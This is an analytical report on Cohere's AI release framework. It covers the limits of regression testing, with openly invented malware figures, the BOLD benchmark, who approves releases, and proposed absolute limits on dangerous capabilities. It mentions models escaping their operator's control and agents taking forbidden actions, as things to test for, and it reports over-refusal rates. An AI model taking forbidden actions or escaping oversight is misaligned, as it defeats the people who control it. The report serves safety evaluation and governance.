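The purchase was completed within a month. Cohere (2026) announced the completion on 13 November and put AISLE's chief executive, Ondrej Vlcek, in charge of a new business, Cohere Cyber. Another AISLE founder, Jaya Baloo, became Cohere's chief information security officer. Cohere also took on the team behind Cubic, which makes AI tools for reviewing code. BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026) reports that the team will help Cohere's engineers spot vulnerabilities.

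These additions mainly address insecure code and weaknesses in customers' systems. They cannot stop someone from misusing a copy of Command A+ that is already on a private server, but they may help potential targets repair their software before an attack. In its October announcement, Cohere listed the risks of more autonomous AI systems among the problems its customers face. This is a broader view of danger than the one behind its 2025 harm table.

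AISLE's skill at finding flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders. Its third founder, Stanislav Fort, has joined Cohere's core model research and training as vice-president of AI security. If his work makes Cohere's models better at finding unknown flaws, the models could also become more useful to attackers, particularly if Cohere releases the weights. Cohere now employs specialists who could test for that before a release, but its framework does not require them to.

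## Can comparison with earlier models reveal new dangers?

Cohere compares each new model with the models it has already launched to decide whether the new one is ready. This is a good way to find faults that a change has introduced, but it can miss a dangerous ability that no earlier model had. Many small declines can also add up without any single release failing the test.

### What the rule does well

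Software engineers call this kind of check regression testing. After changing a program, they rerun old tests to see whether they have broken anything. Language models need it too, because training a model to do one thing can make it worse at another. Cohere built its Command A model by training several specialist versions and averaging their parameters. *Command A* (2025), the technical report, states that giving one specialist more weight usually improved results in its field, but the effect on other fields was "much less predictable". A model could stop refusing some requests it used to refuse this way, and nobody would know without testing.

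The rule is also simple, and it applies to every significant new version. An engineer who finds a serious regression can point to the rule, which requires a fix before launch and is harder for a manager to ignore than a general promise to build safe AI. The rule suits existing customers too, since a bank that has already approved one Cohere model mainly wants to know whether the next one is worse.

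### When a model gains a new ability

The figures below are invented. They compare two models that each receive 100 requests for malware.

| | Earlier model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 90 | 92 |
| Requests answered | 10 | 8 |
| Share of answers that work | 5% | 60% |
| Expected working programs | 0.5 | 4.8 |

The successor produces almost ten times as many working malware programs as its predecessor, but if Cohere measured only refusals, it would conclude that the successor was slightly safer. To produce no more working malware than its predecessor, the successor would have to refuse more than 99 of the 100 requests.

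The choice of test is part of the problem. Cohere could apply the same rule to a count of working programs and notice the increase, but someone would first have to think of counting them. Developers also usually treat a higher score on a skill test as good news. Cohere, for example, presented the jump in command-line skill between Command A Reasoning and Command A+ as progress, and a rule against getting worse gives staff no reason to investigate a higher score.

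Some models have no obvious predecessor. Cohere's *Release Notes* describe North Mini Code, released in June 2026, as the company's "first agentic coding model". Cohere could have compared it with Command A+, a general model about seven times its size, but the framework does not specify which earlier model to use. Command A+ has several possible predecessors because it combines the abilities of earlier models. Its launch post compares it with Command A Reasoning on coding and with Command A Vision on images.

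### When small declines add up

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 test prompts safely and its successor answers 890 safely. If the two results came from independent samples, a difference at least this large would occur nearly half the time even if the models were equally safe. Cohere could reasonably decide that the decline was not significant and launch the successor.

If each of the next nine models loses another percentage point, the last one gives safe answers 80% of the time. The failure rate has doubled from 10% to 20%, although every model passed when compared with the one before it. A comparison with the original model would have shown a statistically significant decline by the third step, when the score reached 87%.

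Cohere's phrase "previously launched model versions" could mean every earlier version, though Cohere does not say so. If it does mean that, the rule would already prevent much of this drift. Cohere could remove the doubt by keeping one model's scores as a minimum, raising the minimum when a better model came out, and never lowering it.

There is no sign of this kind of drift. Command A gave far more safe answers than the updated Command R+, the older model in the comparison. But the over-refusal results show that the rule can be hard to apply. Command A's over-refusal rate was lower than the older model's on XSTest, a public benchmark (1.1%, down from 4.8%), but higher on Cohere's internal test (7.1%, up from 5.3%).

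The percentages Cohere published for the internal test are consistent with a set of 170 prompts. If the set is that size, the increase in the over-refusal rate came from only three prompts, which is well within chance. But with so few prompts, the rate would have to roughly double for a standard statistical test to confirm an increase.

Cohere also has a good reason to keep some discretion. According to *Command A*, 500 evaluation metrics informed the final model. At the usual 5% significance level, about 25 of them would appear to change even if nothing had, and roughly half of those would appear worse. A rule that stopped a launch after any apparent decline would stop nearly every launch. Cohere could avoid this by naming a few safety tests in advance and stating how large a decline on each would trigger the rule.

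### What Cohere measures

Cohere names only one benchmark in its framework, BOLD (Biases in Open-ended Language Generation), which Dhamala and colleagues introduced in 2021. Its prompts are the openings of English Wikipedia sentences about, for example, a profession or a religion, and the model has to continue them. Software then scores the continuations for qualities such as toxicity and how favourably they portray a group.

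Cohere's *Generation Benchmarks*, an older documentation page, gives BOLD results for one of its early models. The ratio of male to female in the model's text was 1.99, positive sentiment was about three times as common as negative, and 5.4 in every 1,000 samples were toxic. Cohere can easily compare these figures between models, but they don't show what level of bias would be acceptable.

BOLD's prompts are ordinary text, not attempts at misuse. They are also in English, while Command A+ supports 48 languages. More importantly for severe risks, BOLD does not measure dangerous skills, so a model could write fairly about every religion and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

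In the framework, Cohere said it evaluated new versions with benchmarks "like BOLD" and published the results. But *Command A*, which appeared about two months later, does not list BOLD among its benchmarks. Cohere may have run BOLD without publishing the results. The table shows the safety tests in Cohere's material on four releases.

| Model | Safety tests described |
|---|---|
| Command R and Command R+ (2024) | Bias, using BOLD |
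| Command A (March 2025) | Five categories of unsafe content, over-refusal, Safety Modes, fairness in summarising CVs |
| Command A Reasoning (August 2025) | Five categories of unsafe content, over-refusal |
| Command A+ (May 2026) | None |

The tests for Command A were much more useful than BOLD for judging how a model handles harmful requests, and Cohere checked its automated methods against the judgements of its own safety specialists. For Command A Reasoning, Cohere (2025) listed a conspiracy theories category where it had previously listed misinformation. Such a change may improve a test, but it makes the new scores harder to compare with the old ones unless Cohere also runs the new test on the earlier model.

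Cohere also compared Command A with other models by having a panel of language models choose the safer of two answers. The panel agreed with human judges 77.7% of the time. When two answers were equally safe, the panel chose the higher-quality one, so a model can win by writing better answers without being any safer.

None of this material describes a test of whether a model can attack a network, help someone make a weapon or escape its operator's control. Neither the model card from Cohere Labs nor Cohere's technical documentation for Command A+ includes safety results. Cohere may test for dangerous abilities privately, but its published material covers harmful content, fairness and refusals, so outsiders can't tell from it whether a new model has gained a dangerous skill.

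### Who approves a release

The framework gives the Chief Scientist the final decision on releases. Phil Blunsom moved from that post to chief technology officer in August 2025, according to BetaKit's *Cohere president Martin Kon stepping down, remains “key member” of the team*, and there is no clear public record of a successor. Blunsom may have kept that authority, or Cohere may have given it to someone else.

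Joelle Pineau became Cohere's first chief AI officer in the same reshuffle. BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs* describes Pineau's job as directing research and product development, while The Logic reported that she would oversee research and advise on products. If she now approves releases, she is judging work she is partly responsible for.

The framework does not require anyone outside model development to agree to the decision. Cohere's modelling organisation carries out the final evaluation, and nothing requires the Chief Scientist to work separately from the people who built the model. Those people know its weaknesses best, but they also have the most to gain from launching it.

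Jaya Baloo, Cohere's first chief information security officer, might be able to provide a more independent check. Her job, which Cohere announced on 12 November 2026, is mainly about security and customers' trust, and the framework, written before her appointment, gives her no say over releases. Cohere could change this by requiring her agreement whenever a model came close to a dangerous level of ability. The company would still be making the decision itself, but it would no longer depend on one person who might also be in charge of building the model.

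### A short list of absolute limits

The smallest change that would close the gap is to keep the no-regression rule and add a few tests of dangerous abilities, each with a limit that does not depend on earlier models. The limits below are examples, and Cohere would need specialists to set real ones.

| Danger | Test | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Requests for harmful code, counting the programs that work | Fewer than 1 working program per 100 requests |
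| Network attack | Ten attempts at a simulated company network | No complete break-in |
| Biological weapons | Written questions about laboratory problems | A score below that of a typical expert |
| Agents exceeding their permissions | Simulated office tasks that include forbidden actions | Fewer than 1 forbidden action per 1,000 tasks |

Under this malware limit, the earlier model in the first example would pass at 0.5 working programs per 100 requests, while its successor would fail at 4.8. Cohere would need a large enough test to be confident in the result. For example, if a model produced no working malware in 300 requests, Cohere could be about 95% confident that the true rate for similar requests was below 1 in 100.

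A model that exceeded a limit would not launch until safeguards had reduced the risk. For an open-weight release, Cohere would have to run the network and biology tests on a copy trained not to refuse, because users could make such a copy themselves. If that copy exceeded a limit, Cohere could still offer the model through its monitored hosted service.

Running the tests would cost little. At AISI's figure of $85 per attempt for closed models on a simulated network, ten attempts would cost $850. Building the tests and finding the limits of what a model can do would cost much more. Ten specialists at $300,000 each would cost Cohere $3 million a year, or 1.25% of its reported recurring revenue of $240 million in 2025. A developer with annual revenue of $10 million would have to spend 30% of its revenue on the same team, so it would probably need to rely on public benchmarks and government testers.

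Cohere could object that evaluation already slows its work. *Command A* calls it "a significant bottleneck" because testing each candidate model takes a lot of computing time. This is mainly a problem when developers compare many candidates. Cohere could run most of the tests for dangerous abilities only on the model it intends to launch, though testing earlier would leave more time to fix problems.

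Some customers want the abilities that the tests would limit, and this problem is harder to avoid. The skill that AISLE's systems use to find software flaws, for example, can serve both defenders and attackers, so a single limit on hacking skill could block a useful security product. Cohere could instead set different limits for different kinds of release, allowing vetted customers to use a skilled model on its hosted service while refusing to publish the weights.

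A short list would also miss dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Red teams would still have to look for those dangers, and Cohere would need to add new tests when they found one.
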